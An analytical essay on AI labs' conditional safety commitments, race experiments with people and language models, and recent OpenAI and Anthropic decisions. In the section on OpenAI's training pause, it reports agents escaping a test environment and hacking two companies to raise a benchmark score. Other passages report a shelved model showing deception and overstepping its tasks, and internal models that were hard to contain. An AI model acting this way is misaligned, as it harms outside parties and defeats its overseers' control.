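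Outsiders could tell the two types apart much better from evidence of whether the trigger had been met than from a record of how often a company relaxes. Relaxing would not count against a company if they could confirm that a rival had released a dangerous model with weak safeguards, but the company would look much worse than it does in the table if they could show that no rival had done so. A company could also earn trust by showing that its trigger had been met and keeping its safeguards anyway.

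Companies may not want to be so easy to judge. In *The Politics of Ambiguity*, Alesina and Cukierman found that politicians in office may prefer procedures that make it harder for voters to identify their true preferences. Undefined terms such as "significant lead" could serve the same purpose for a company, but they can also be innocent, since nobody can foresee exactly what a future race will look like.

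A promise that a company repeatedly weakens can still have some value if each change hurts the company. Arce and Villa (2026), in *Sovereign Risk with Endogenous Debt Limits*, ask why governments set debt limits that they keep raising. In their model, a government can revise an inherited limit, but doing so causes it political or institutional harm. The limit makes lenders less worried about future borrowing, so they charge less interest, even if total borrowing doesn't fall.

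OpenAI's duty to acknowledge an adjustment publicly invites criticism and gives outsiders a claim to check. Anthropic has no equivalent duty when it stops believing it has a significant lead, so outsiders might not learn that its leader-restraint clause had ever applied, and could hardly blame the company for letting it lapse.

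## Experiments with people and language models

In an experimental game modeled on the AI race, people copied a rival's unsafe choices much more clearly than they responded to being ahead or behind. Language models playing the same game differed so much from one another that their results are a poor guide to how companies behave. Patent-race experiments give mixed support to the theory that effort peaks when rivals are level. None of these experiments varied how often the lead changed or gave players a conditional promise to keep.

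### A race between two players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Domingos and Han recruited people online and paired them as rival companies in a version of Han and colleagues' race. In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe development moved a player forward by 1 step and unsafe development by 1.5. Unsafe development also paid 2.4 instead of 1 against a safe rival, and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. After the fifth round, the race had a 20% chance of ending each round. The player in front at the end won 100, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

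At the end of the race, a winner could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in it. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

The main analysis covers 2,888 choices that 338 people made from the second round on. They chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% when it was 60% or 90%. Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, and that their attitude to risk, measured by a separate gambling task, would affect how often they chose unsafe development. The data supported neither prediction. A model in which players copy the most profitable strategies predicts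 unsafe choices 99% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%, so people responded to the danger much less than they had reason to.

The strongest predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's choice in the previous round. A player who was level with the rival and had a 50% chance of choosing unsafe after both had played safe would have an estimated 65% chance if the rival had played unsafe instead.

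The evidence for the effect in the study's title is weaker. The next table applies the same estimates to a player who is equally likely to choose either option when tied.

| Previous round | Chance of an unsafe choice, one step behind | Chance of an unsafe choice, one step ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 57% | 43% |
| Only the rival unsafe | 52% | 48% |
| Only the player unsafe | 46% | 54% |
| Both unsafe | 45% | 55% |

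Players who had fallen behind were more likely to make unsafe choices mainly when both players had just been safe. After a player's own unsafe choice, the pattern reversed. Even the result in the first row is barely statistically significant when the analysis accounts for each player's first choice (p = 0.048), and it is not significant otherwise (p = 0.113). Domingos and Han also looked for this effect only after their original predictions had failed.

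Position is hard to study in this game because a player can only get ahead by being unsafe more often than the rival. A player with a one-step lead has played two more unsafe rounds than the rival. Leaders have therefore already shown less caution, which could hide some of the effect of falling behind.

The setback rule, by contrast, may make the experiment exaggerate how reckless followers would be. Only winners can suffer a setback, so a player who expects to lose risks nothing by being unsafe. A real lab in third place could still be harmed by its own accidents.

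The analysis also assumes that each step in the gap between players has the same effect on unsafe choices, so it could not have detected a peak in those choices when players were level. This is the most dangerous case in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

For conditional commitments, the players' tendency to become less careful when a rival was careless matters more than the effect of their position. A relaxation clause formally permits a company to do what these players did anyway. If executives react the same way, one careless lab could do more damage than a change of leader.

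### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the game. Each model played 30 two-player races against a copy of itself. They then trained one statistical model for each language model, and one for people, to predict the next choice from five facts about the race. The last two columns show how heavily those predictions relied on two of the facts.

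| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Weight on the rival's last choice | Weight on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | 48% | 14% |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% | 33% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | 15% | 23% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | Between 73% and 83% | 34% | 27% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% | 13% |

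GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe about as often as people were, but its choices depended much less on what its rival had just done. The weights are only a rough guide, because the predictions for people were 54% accurate, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

Claude Opus 5's figure of 43% is misleading. The model almost always acted unsafely when the maximum risk was low and safely when it was high. Its copy did the same, so the rival's last choice mainly indicated the risk level. Two copies that make the same choices also stay tied, which probably explains why the gap had no weight. Races between copies are therefore a poor way to study leads.

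People also varied much more than any one model. When Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of play into 11 common patterns, they found all 11 among people. GPT-5-nano followed just three mostly safe patterns in 95% of its games.

Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five companies, using only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano. Adding companies did not consistently make either model less safe. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe between 84% and 87% of the time. Adding a company also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so these figures do not isolate the effect of competition.

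In these larger races, GPT-5-nano was unsafe more often when it was further behind, rising from 20% of the time when it was first or tied for first to 30% in the middle and 33% in last place. But when the instructions described its executive as strongly risk-seeking, the order reversed, and leaders were unsafe 63% of the time, compared with 50% for those in last place. Pham and colleagues suggest that the leaders were ahead because they had already been unsafe more often. GPT-5.4-nano's position made little difference to how often it was unsafe.

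The description of the executive had a much larger effect than position. Changing it from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. An experimenter can therefore get nearly any level of safety from some models by changing a sentence in the prompt. Among people, the attitude to risk that Domingos and Han measured before the race was almost uncorrelated with unsafe choices (−0.015).

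It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues report a detailed test of this only for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Larger models may do much better.

### Do people try hardest when they are level?

Patent-race experiments measure effort rather than safety. Kassab and Xie had 94 people play 470 races to 16 points, for a prize of 5 Canadian dollars. In each round, a player could invest nothing, buy one point at a low cost, or buy two points at four times that cost. If both players invested, each gained an extra point, which represented what companies learn from each other's research.

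| Average investment per round | Level | Ahead | Behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long races (starting at or near 0 points) | 1.65 | 1.47 | 0.84 |
| Short races (starting at 8 points or more) | 1.76 | 1.54 | 0.96 |

Theory predicts this order. Players who started two or four points ahead won about 95% of the time. In theory, a follower that far behind should quit immediately, and the leader should finish without wasting money. Kassab and Xie still found some wasted spending in these races, though less than in races that started level.

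The results were less clear when luck affected progress. *Racing with uncertainty: A patent race experiment* (Zizzo, 2002) tested Harris and Vickers' model. Leaders did not invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind, and the size of the gap mostly did not affect investment as the model predicted. Level players invested more near the finish, but investment generally rose as players made progress, so being level may not have been the reason. Because AI research involves a lot of luck, this result is at least as relevant as Kassab and Xie's.

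How hard level players try also depends on how much they earn while level. In *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2014) paid a leader 200 points a round and a follower nothing. Level players got 100 points each under the mildest competition and nothing under the fiercest. Players bought a chance of moving up one step, and followers had 30 percentage points added to their chance for free because copying is easier than inventing.

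In one experiment with 86 people, Aghion and colleagues randomly assigned each pair to start level or one step apart. Fierce competition led level players to invest more, which raised their chance of success by about 10 percentage points when they expected a long game and about 6 points when they expected a short one. It led followers to invest less, especially in short games. In a second experiment, 118 people played for 50 rounds at each of three levels of competition, and fiercer competition left fewer pairs level.

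These results support the theory that strong competition between equals leads one to pull ahead and discourages the other. They do not show whether tied players try harder than leaders, because a leader in the first experiment could not invest until its rival had caught up.

Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010) studied contests with several prizes and no fixed end in *Understanding perpetual R&D races*. In theory, small changes in the rules determine whether rivals keep competing or one gains an entrenched lead. Participants were much less sensitive to the rules, and in most versions of the contest one player gained an entrenched lead.

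Even if labs do work hardest when they are level, they are not necessarily less safe then. Extra effort in a patent race costs the player money but endangers nobody. Two level labs could hire more researchers, cut safety tests or do both, but players in these experiments can only increase their effort, which is like hiring more researchers.

### Forgiving an apparent breach

People can be more patient than the cartel members in Green and Porter's model, who punish one another even when nobody has cheated. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a computer sometimes reversed a player's choice, so players could not tell whether a rival had meant to defect. Where the payoffs made cooperation sustainable, the successful strategies did not punish a first defection, and many returned to cooperation after punishing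 a rival.

Patience helps because it makes mistaken retaliation rarer. Suppose the computer reverses one choice in eight and both players always intend to cooperate. At least one of them will appear to defect in 23% of rounds (1 − (7/8)²). A player who retaliates after every apparent defection will wrongly want to punish the other in one round in eight, while a player who waits for two in a row has a 1 in 64 chance of seeing them in any given pair of consecutive rounds.

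Labs that often overtake each other for innocent reasons could use the same approach and treat a first surprise as bad luck. A player in a game for small sums loses very little by forgiving a rival, but if a lab waits for a second surprise, the first may already have given its rival a permanent lead.

Cooperation also seems to weaken as a race nears its end. Kassab and Xie describe a patent-race experiment by Silipo (2005), in which players could choose their investments jointly or separately. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate than those who started apart, but they stopped cooperating as they approached the finish. This is a bad sign for Anthropic's leader-restraint clause, which may take effect only in what companies see as the final stretch.

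### An experiment on changing leads

Participants in these studies were mostly students or online workers playing alone for small sums. Domingos and Han's races lasted fewer than ten rounds on average, and players saw their rival's past choices and exact progress. AI companies know much less about each other, and their accidents can harm people outside the race.

A better experiment would vary how often the lead changes independently of safety and the size of the gap. Pairs of players could run companies whose ranking depended on random breakthroughs. The follower would have a 5% chance of taking the lead each round in half the races and a 40% chance in the other half. The leader would always be two steps ahead, so only the frequency of lead changes would differ. An accident would cost both players money, whoever caused it.

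Each of these groups would then split into three. One would make no promise, one would promise to develop safely while in the lead, and one would promise to develop safely unless a rival had been unsafe. Players would get imperfect information about their rival and decide for themselves whether the condition in a promise applied, as companies do. A third person, who saw only the players' public announcements, would bet on whether each was keeping its word.

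This design would measure how often each clause applied, whether players obeyed it when doing so put them at a disadvantage, whether they returned to safe behavior once an excuse no longer applied, and how much outsiders trusted them. If the earlier theory is right, when both players promise to be safe while leading, their promises should last longer if the lead changes often. Outsiders should also learn less from a player's use of a relaxation clause if valid excuses are common.

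The variation between people in Domingos and Han's study suggests that the experiment would need about 810 players, 135 in each of the six groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting an eight-point difference in unsafe choices. The true number would be higher because two players in the same race influence each other.

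## What companies have done under competitive pressure

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have used a relaxation clause. Anthropic instead loosened its commitments by rewriting its policy, before the situation it feared had arisen. Both companies held models back in 2026, apparently because of how those models behaved or what they could do, not because of a commitment tied to their rank among labs. These cases are too few to establish what caused any of the decisions.

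The table sets three policy changes and three cases of restraint against the public ranking on Epoch AI's index.

| Date | What happened | The company's position | What happened to the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 15, 2024 | Anthropic broadens its relaxation clause | Behind OpenAI | OpenAI keeps it until March 2025 |
| April 15, 2025 | OpenAI adopts a relaxation clause | Behind Google | OpenAI retakes it the next day |
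| February 24, 2026 | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | Behind OpenAI | Anthropic takes it in June at the earliest |
| April 7, 2026 | Anthropic reveals Mythos but holds it back | Behind OpenAI | OpenAI extends it 16 days later |
| July and August 2026 | OpenAI pauses some training | Level with Anthropic or just behind | OpenAI retakes it in early September |
| September 28, 2026 | Reuters reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Level with Anthropic or just ahead | Anthropic takes it on November 9 |

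All three policy changes, two by Anthropic and one by OpenAI, came while the company was behind, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that being behind affected the timing. Between February 2024 and June 2026, Anthropic was behind 85% of the time and OpenAI 20%. If rank had no effect on timing, the chance that all three changes would come while the company was behind would still be 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.2, or about 14%. OpenAI also made its change one day before it retook the lead with o3, which it must already have finished.

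### A clause that nobody has announced using

Anthropic's safety policy had a relaxation clause before OpenAI's did. According to GovAI, the 2023 version let Anthropic relax its commitments in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the clause to cover any developer that passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Under the new version, if Anthropic lowered its safeguards in response, it would make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

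OpenAI's clause of April 2025 attracted much more hostile attention. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) quote Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute as saying that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said that competitive pressure really governed the company's decisions. The news report *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) also treated the clause as a sign of growing pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI itself presented the update as a sharper focus on specific risks, with stronger requirements for reducing them.

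OpenAI must publicly acknowledge any adjustment it makes under the clause, and it does not appear to have announced one. In the earlier calculation, a trigger would occur about 0.5 times a year if only new leaders could cause one, and about 1.5 times a year if followers could too. The chance of no trigger in the 20 months since April 2025 would be 43% at the lower rate and 8% at the higher rate. So careless releases of sufficiently dangerous models may be rarer than assumed in the higher estimate, or OpenAI may not use the clause every time it could. OpenAI can also consider rivals' weaker safeguards in its ordinary decisions, which it does not have to announce.

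### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026, when it withdrew the central pledge of version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) and the promise to pause if its safeguards weren't ready. GovAI describes several related changes:

- Anthropic had specified safeguards for two levels of capability beyond its current models, and now specifies them only for the next level.
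- It turned its plan for security against state-backed theft of its models into a recommendation for the whole industry.
- It no longer promises a detailed case that it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level once a model can do the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It also added regular Risk Reports and a public roadmap of safety goals, though it does not treat those goals as hard commitments.

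The rewrite reversed Anthropic's starting point. The old policy set strict requirements for future models, which Anthropic could relax if competitors were careless. The new one sets looser requirements, which Anthropic tightens if competitors are careful or if it has a clear lead. If Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing, the looser requirements now stay in place, whereas under the old policy the strict ones would have.

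Anthropic says in the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that if one developer paused to install safeguards while others pressed ahead without them, the least careful developers "would set the pace" and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that he saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reports. Chief executive Dario Amodei and the board approved the new policy unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*.

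But Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", and that it was preparing for something it considered likely. The old policy let Anthropic relax its commitments only if a rival was passing a threshold, or about to, without equivalent safeguards. By rewriting the policy, Anthropic could loosen its commitments without identifying such a rival.

Anthropic was roughly level with OpenAI or slightly ahead when its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, and it kept the same sentence in that version. Soon afterwards, OpenAI paused some of its training while the race continued. This came closer to the feared situation, but the pause was short and partial, and OpenAI's rivals also had safeguards.

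### Was the rewrite a response to rivals?

The timing does not suggest that Anthropic wrote version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in reaction to any particular rival. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, who recalls early discussion of something like version 3 in January 2025. Staff had wide access to similar drafts for at least three months before the release. The lead changed four times between January 2025 and February 2026, so the rankings shifted repeatedly while Anthropic was working on the idea.

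Anthropic's own progress may have mattered more. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic acknowledged that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold of being able to do an entry-level researcher's work. Version 3 replaced that threshold with a much higher one. A company with a stable lead would also have faced this problem as its models improved.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, defended it mainly as a way of fixing a flawed design. According to GovAI, he argued that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could require extremely expensive safeguards or a pause. He also argued that the strongest security standard under discussion was not currently possible, and that Anthropic could not wisely choose binding promises about the distant future. In his view, ambitious but achievable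 goals do more to improve safety.

Karnofsky rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the race because he thinks some companies close behind the frontier would treat one lab's pause as an opportunity. A player in a one-round prisoner's dilemma would do the same, so his objection is stronger if those companies would also refuse a joint pause. If so, neither a conditional promise nor a better way to verify it would get them to slow down.

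His argument about incentives is persuasive, but Anthropic could accept it without dropping every burdensome commitment. GovAI suggests that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, or required the board to approve the deployment of models above a certain level. These promises would burden Anthropic much less than a pause, so they would create less pressure to underestimate a model.

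### The cost in trust

Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for admitting the change before a crisis, but argues that it broke promises people had relied on. He expects this to make later agreements harder, among labs and between labs and governments. He also worries that Anthropic can now use a less careful competitor as an excuse for almost any risk.

Anthropic had always reserved the right to change its policy, so much of the dispute is about what its staff led people to expect. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, told Mowshowitz's readers that Anthropic employees had described the policy to him as binding more than a dozen times. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, once dismissed a critic by insisting that the conditions for a pause were very clear. Hubinger now says he meant that the policy stated the conditions clearly, not that Anthropic would never change them.

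Thomas supports the new policy but concedes that much of the original text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, made the commitments look far more ironclad than they proved to be. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, argues that Anthropic benefited from that impression when it recruited safety-minded staff and answered critics. Thomas agrees that the original policy helped somewhat with recruitment, but he thinks other promises mattered more.

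GovAI was less alarmed, partly because its researchers had already doubted that Anthropic would pause and knew about the relaxation clause. This fits the theory of reputation, in which observers learn less from a broken promise if they already doubted it would be kept. People who had thought the pledge was unconditional had much more reason to change their minds about Anthropic.

The loss of trust may also discourage other companies from making demanding promises. One reader of Mowshowitz's post complained that safety advocates were punishing Anthropic more harshly for its broken promises than OpenAI for caring less about safety. If the public generally reacts this way, a company can protect its reputation by promising little.

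GovAI feared that other companies would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies, because many had modelled those policies on Anthropic's. OpenAI did not immediately do so. In May 2026, it still called its Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026), and that summer it slowed work on a model to comply with the framework.

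### Anthropic holds back Mythos

Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost. On April 7, six days after his post, Anthropic revealed an unreleased model called Claude Mythos. Axios reported that the model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone undetected in widely used software for nearly two decades. Anthropic released a safer version in June, and its executive Dianne Penn called that release "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

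Anthropic delayed the release of Mythos but didn't pause development, so this probably doesn't meet Mowshowitz's test. The delay could still have hurt Anthropic's competitive position, since releasing Mythos might have given it about two more months in first place on the public rankings.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro 16 days after Anthropic revealed Mythos, extending its public lead to 5.8 points. OpenAI could not have developed the model in 16 days, so the release did not depend on Anthropic's restraint. But Anthropic's delay in releasing Mythos may have left OpenAI with a larger public lead than it would otherwise have had.

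Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause, and nothing in its new policy clearly required it to hold Mythos back because of its position in the race. A company can therefore show restraint without a binding promise, as Karnofsky expected. But outsiders could not have counted on that restraint in advance, and the pledge was mainly meant to let them do so.

In June, Anthropic acted more like a company that wants everyone to hold back but won't do so alone. On June 4 it called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. Five days later it released Claude Fable 5, which put it level with OpenAI or slightly ahead. The two actions are consistent because Anthropic had already said it would not commit to stopping unilaterally.

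### OpenAI pauses part of its training

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then restarted them individually under tighter controls.

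OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 18, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had given no date for resuming it.

Meanwhile, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) that it could not rule out a Critical cybersecurity rating for Astra, a different model from the one involved in the breach. A model with that rating might, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. Eleven days later, a significant amount of that work was still paused, and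 OpenAI was prioritizing safety research as it moved work to more secure systems.

Axios suggested that OpenAI could be the first frontier lab to commit to slowing progress on one of its own models because of cyber risks. OpenAI made the commitment because its ordinary framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, regardless of what rivals do. It did not announce that it was using its relaxation clause, although Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that their models had reached real organisations' systems during tests. Those incidents alone would not have shown that either company had a comparable model with weaker safeguards.

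During the pause, OpenAI was level with Anthropic or just behind on the public rankings, but it was preparing a better model. It released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after announcing the possible Critical rating, and regained first place on Epoch's index. Astra scored two points higher than Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released by then.

OpenAI said that its security work had caused "great cost and delays" to frontier research, but the effect on its rank was small. At 14 points a year, two weeks of progress is about half a point, while Astra's two-point advantage equaled about seven weeks of progress. Part of OpenAI's research also continued during the pause. The pause is therefore weak evidence about what a lab would do if it were likely to lose the lead by showing restraint.

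OpenAI also soon moved beyond Astra's level. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that, within days of Astra's release, OpenAI revealed that a more powerful unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize math problems. The same week, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that no lab could responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

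### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI was at or near the front when it next showed restraint. Reuters reported on September 28, 2026 (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*) that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The reported problems included more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks.

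OpenAI withheld the model even though its lead was narrow at best and Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic first. This is the closest case to what a leader-restraint clause would require, although OpenAI has no such clause.

Anthropic had tied for the lead on Epoch's index by late October and moved five points ahead on November 9 with Claude Fable 5.2. It may have benefited from OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-6.1, but OpenAI would probably have lost the lead anyway. Even GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on November 17, was probably still behind Fable 5.2. If GPT-6.1 was no better than Astra, releasing it in October would have strengthened OpenAI's position for a few weeks at most.

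No public evidence shows that Anthropic brought forward the release of Fable 5.2 because OpenAI had shelved a model, and Anthropic must have been developing Fable 5.2 for some time. The case shows that a lab near the front can withhold a model without an agreement with its closest rival, at least when its own tests have found a serious problem.

### Criticism of the new leader

Anthropic's rewrite of its safety commitments was still damaging its reputation when the company moved clearly ahead in November. On November 18, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the organisers cited the company's decision to drop unilateral pause commitments and accused it of racing to build the technology it warned about.

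The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI development to go faster, so they may not all have wanted Anthropic to restore its old pledge. But the statement shows that a company can keep losing trust over a dropped promise long after it has changed the policy and moved up the rankings.

Six days later, Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. Both companies reportedly had internal models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could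 slow releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Withholding these models would lengthen the deployment lag, which could also make a joint pause in development harder to arrange unless labs disclose their internal progress, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest.

### Do labs hurry after a rival's launch?

Between February 2024 and June 2026, OpenAI released a new leading model about every 83 days while it was ahead (eight in 662 days) and every 42 days while it was behind (four in 169 days). At first glance, it appears to speed up when it falls behind.

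But rivals are more likely to overtake an older model, whose successor may already be nearly ready. The gaps between OpenAI's own leading models were longer when a rival took the lead in between. OpenAI took 120 days to go from o1 to o3, when Google overtook it, and 133 days to go from GPT-5.5 Pro to GPT-6 Astra, when Anthropic did. While it led without interruption from December 2025 to April 2026, it released three new leading models at an average interval of 44 days. Longer gaps give rivals more time to overtake, so these figures don't show that falling behind slows OpenAI down either.

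Anthropic's releases came closer together in spring 2026, with intervals of 70, 42 and then 12 days from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, so Anthropic might have hurried in response. However, the 12-day interval probably means that Anthropic was preparing several models at once.

Companies can also choose when to announce a model that is already finished. OpenAI released models within days of Anthropic in February and November 2026, but coincidence or the timing of announcements is a more likely explanation than OpenAI suddenly cutting short months of testing.

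There is little direct evidence about testing. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had completed its latest evaluations three days after its own three-month deadline, and that some of them lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The longer interval may have improved each evaluation, but at the recent pace, the leading model changes three or four times in six months. Anthropic also required new tests after a fourfold increase in effective computing power (a measure that includes more efficient methods), so a large enough advance would have triggered tests before the deadline.

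OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Goldman and Kahn quote Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who saw a wider pattern of companies launching models before or without the documents they had promised. Without a report, outsiders cannot check whether a company did less testing, though a missing report does not prove that it did.

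Chris Painter of METR saw Anthropic's 2026 rewrite as a sign that methods for assessing risk were falling behind AI capabilities. He also worried that, without a fixed threshold for halting development, danger could grow gradually without setting off an alarm. That could happen even if one company always led, because its models could still improve faster than the methods for testing them.

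## Rules that do not depend on who is ahead

One test of a safety rule is whether it would still apply if the lead changed next month. A rule that depends only on a company's own models and safeguards usually passes. Simple changes would bring the existing clauses closer to passing, though each has a drawback. Anthropic's new waiting period for its strongest models might fail, because it covers only models that advance the frontier. A limit on every lab's speed would pass, but the White House Accord does not contain one, and the US bill that might lead to one is not yet law.

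### Repairing the clauses

A clause could ignore any lead that is too small or too short. In the earlier example of false triggers, noise in a monthly index made a clause switch between two close labs four or five times a year. Requiring three updates in a row in the other lab's favour would reduce this to about once every three years, but a real lead change would then take two to three months to count. Three of the ten completed lab leads between February 2024 and November 2026 lasted less than two months, so the clause would never have applied to those leaders.

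Requiring a minimum margin makes a relaxation clause harder to use, but it also makes a leader-restraint clause easier to escape. It would be safer if a leader's duty to hold back began on modest evidence of a lead and ended only after a rival had been clearly ahead for some months. Under Anthropic's clause, the duty begins only on clear evidence, and a change of belief is enough to end it. The safer rule would sometimes require Anthropic to hold back after losing the lead.

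Relaxations of safeguards could expire after, say, 90 days unless the company showed that the trigger still existed. In the earlier calculation with frequent lead changes, a company that never restored its safeguards had a 92% chance of lowering them within five years. With a 90-day expiry, it would operate with lowered safeguards about 12% of the time, or 23% if each rival's fault lasted six months and the company kept renewing. Each renewal would take staff time, and customers might resent the return of restrictions. An expiry date also can't undo the release of a model's weights.

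Another repair is to make the trigger depend on a rival's safeguards rather than its capability. OpenAI's relaxation clause already depends mainly on safeguards, but Anthropic's duty to delay ends when a rival comes close, however careful that rival is. Anthropic could instead promise to hold back until a rival had a comparable model with clearly weaker protections. A careful rival could then take the lead without freeing Anthropic from its promise. However, Anthropic could fall behind for months, safeguards are harder to measure than capabilities, and one careless rival that caught up could still end the duty.

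Finally, an outside body could confirm that a trigger is real. In the earlier example, OpenAI had a 26% chance of at least one false trigger a year. If an evaluator also had to agree, and made the same mistake as OpenAI one time in ten, the chance would fall to 3%. The improvement would be smaller if both relied on the same public evidence. Confirmation would also take time, and the evaluator could learn little about an unreleased model unless the rival gave it access.

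### Proposals to slow every lab

Even with these repairs, each company would set its own pace. "Pacing the Frontier", the AI employees' petition of July 2026, calls for the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to slow development across the industry. The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They don't ask any company to slow down now, and they propose no particular limit.

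Anthropic had argued in June that a pause by one company would mainly change who leads, as The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reported. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps that depend on progressively more people:

1. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic committed to this alone.
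2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. This needs other companies and, because of legal obstacles, government support.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026) outlined a US law and described what Anthropic was already doing. The table compares the two, with further details from Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) and Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026).

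| Measure | What Anthropic does alone | What Amodei wants the law to require |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Has begun working with them | Employee-like access at every frontier company |
| Wait before using a new model to improve later ones | 14 days, as an experiment | 60 to 90 days at first, with an agency able to extend it |
| Limits on training | Has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January | Risk assessments before training, and government power to block it |
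| Limits on release | Has paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve | Mandatory outside testing, and government power to block releases |

Anthropic's delay in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, depends on its own security and alignment work. Its pause in releases depends on its classifiers, the systems that detect misuse. A lead change would not remove the reason for either, though Anthropic could still end either one at any time.

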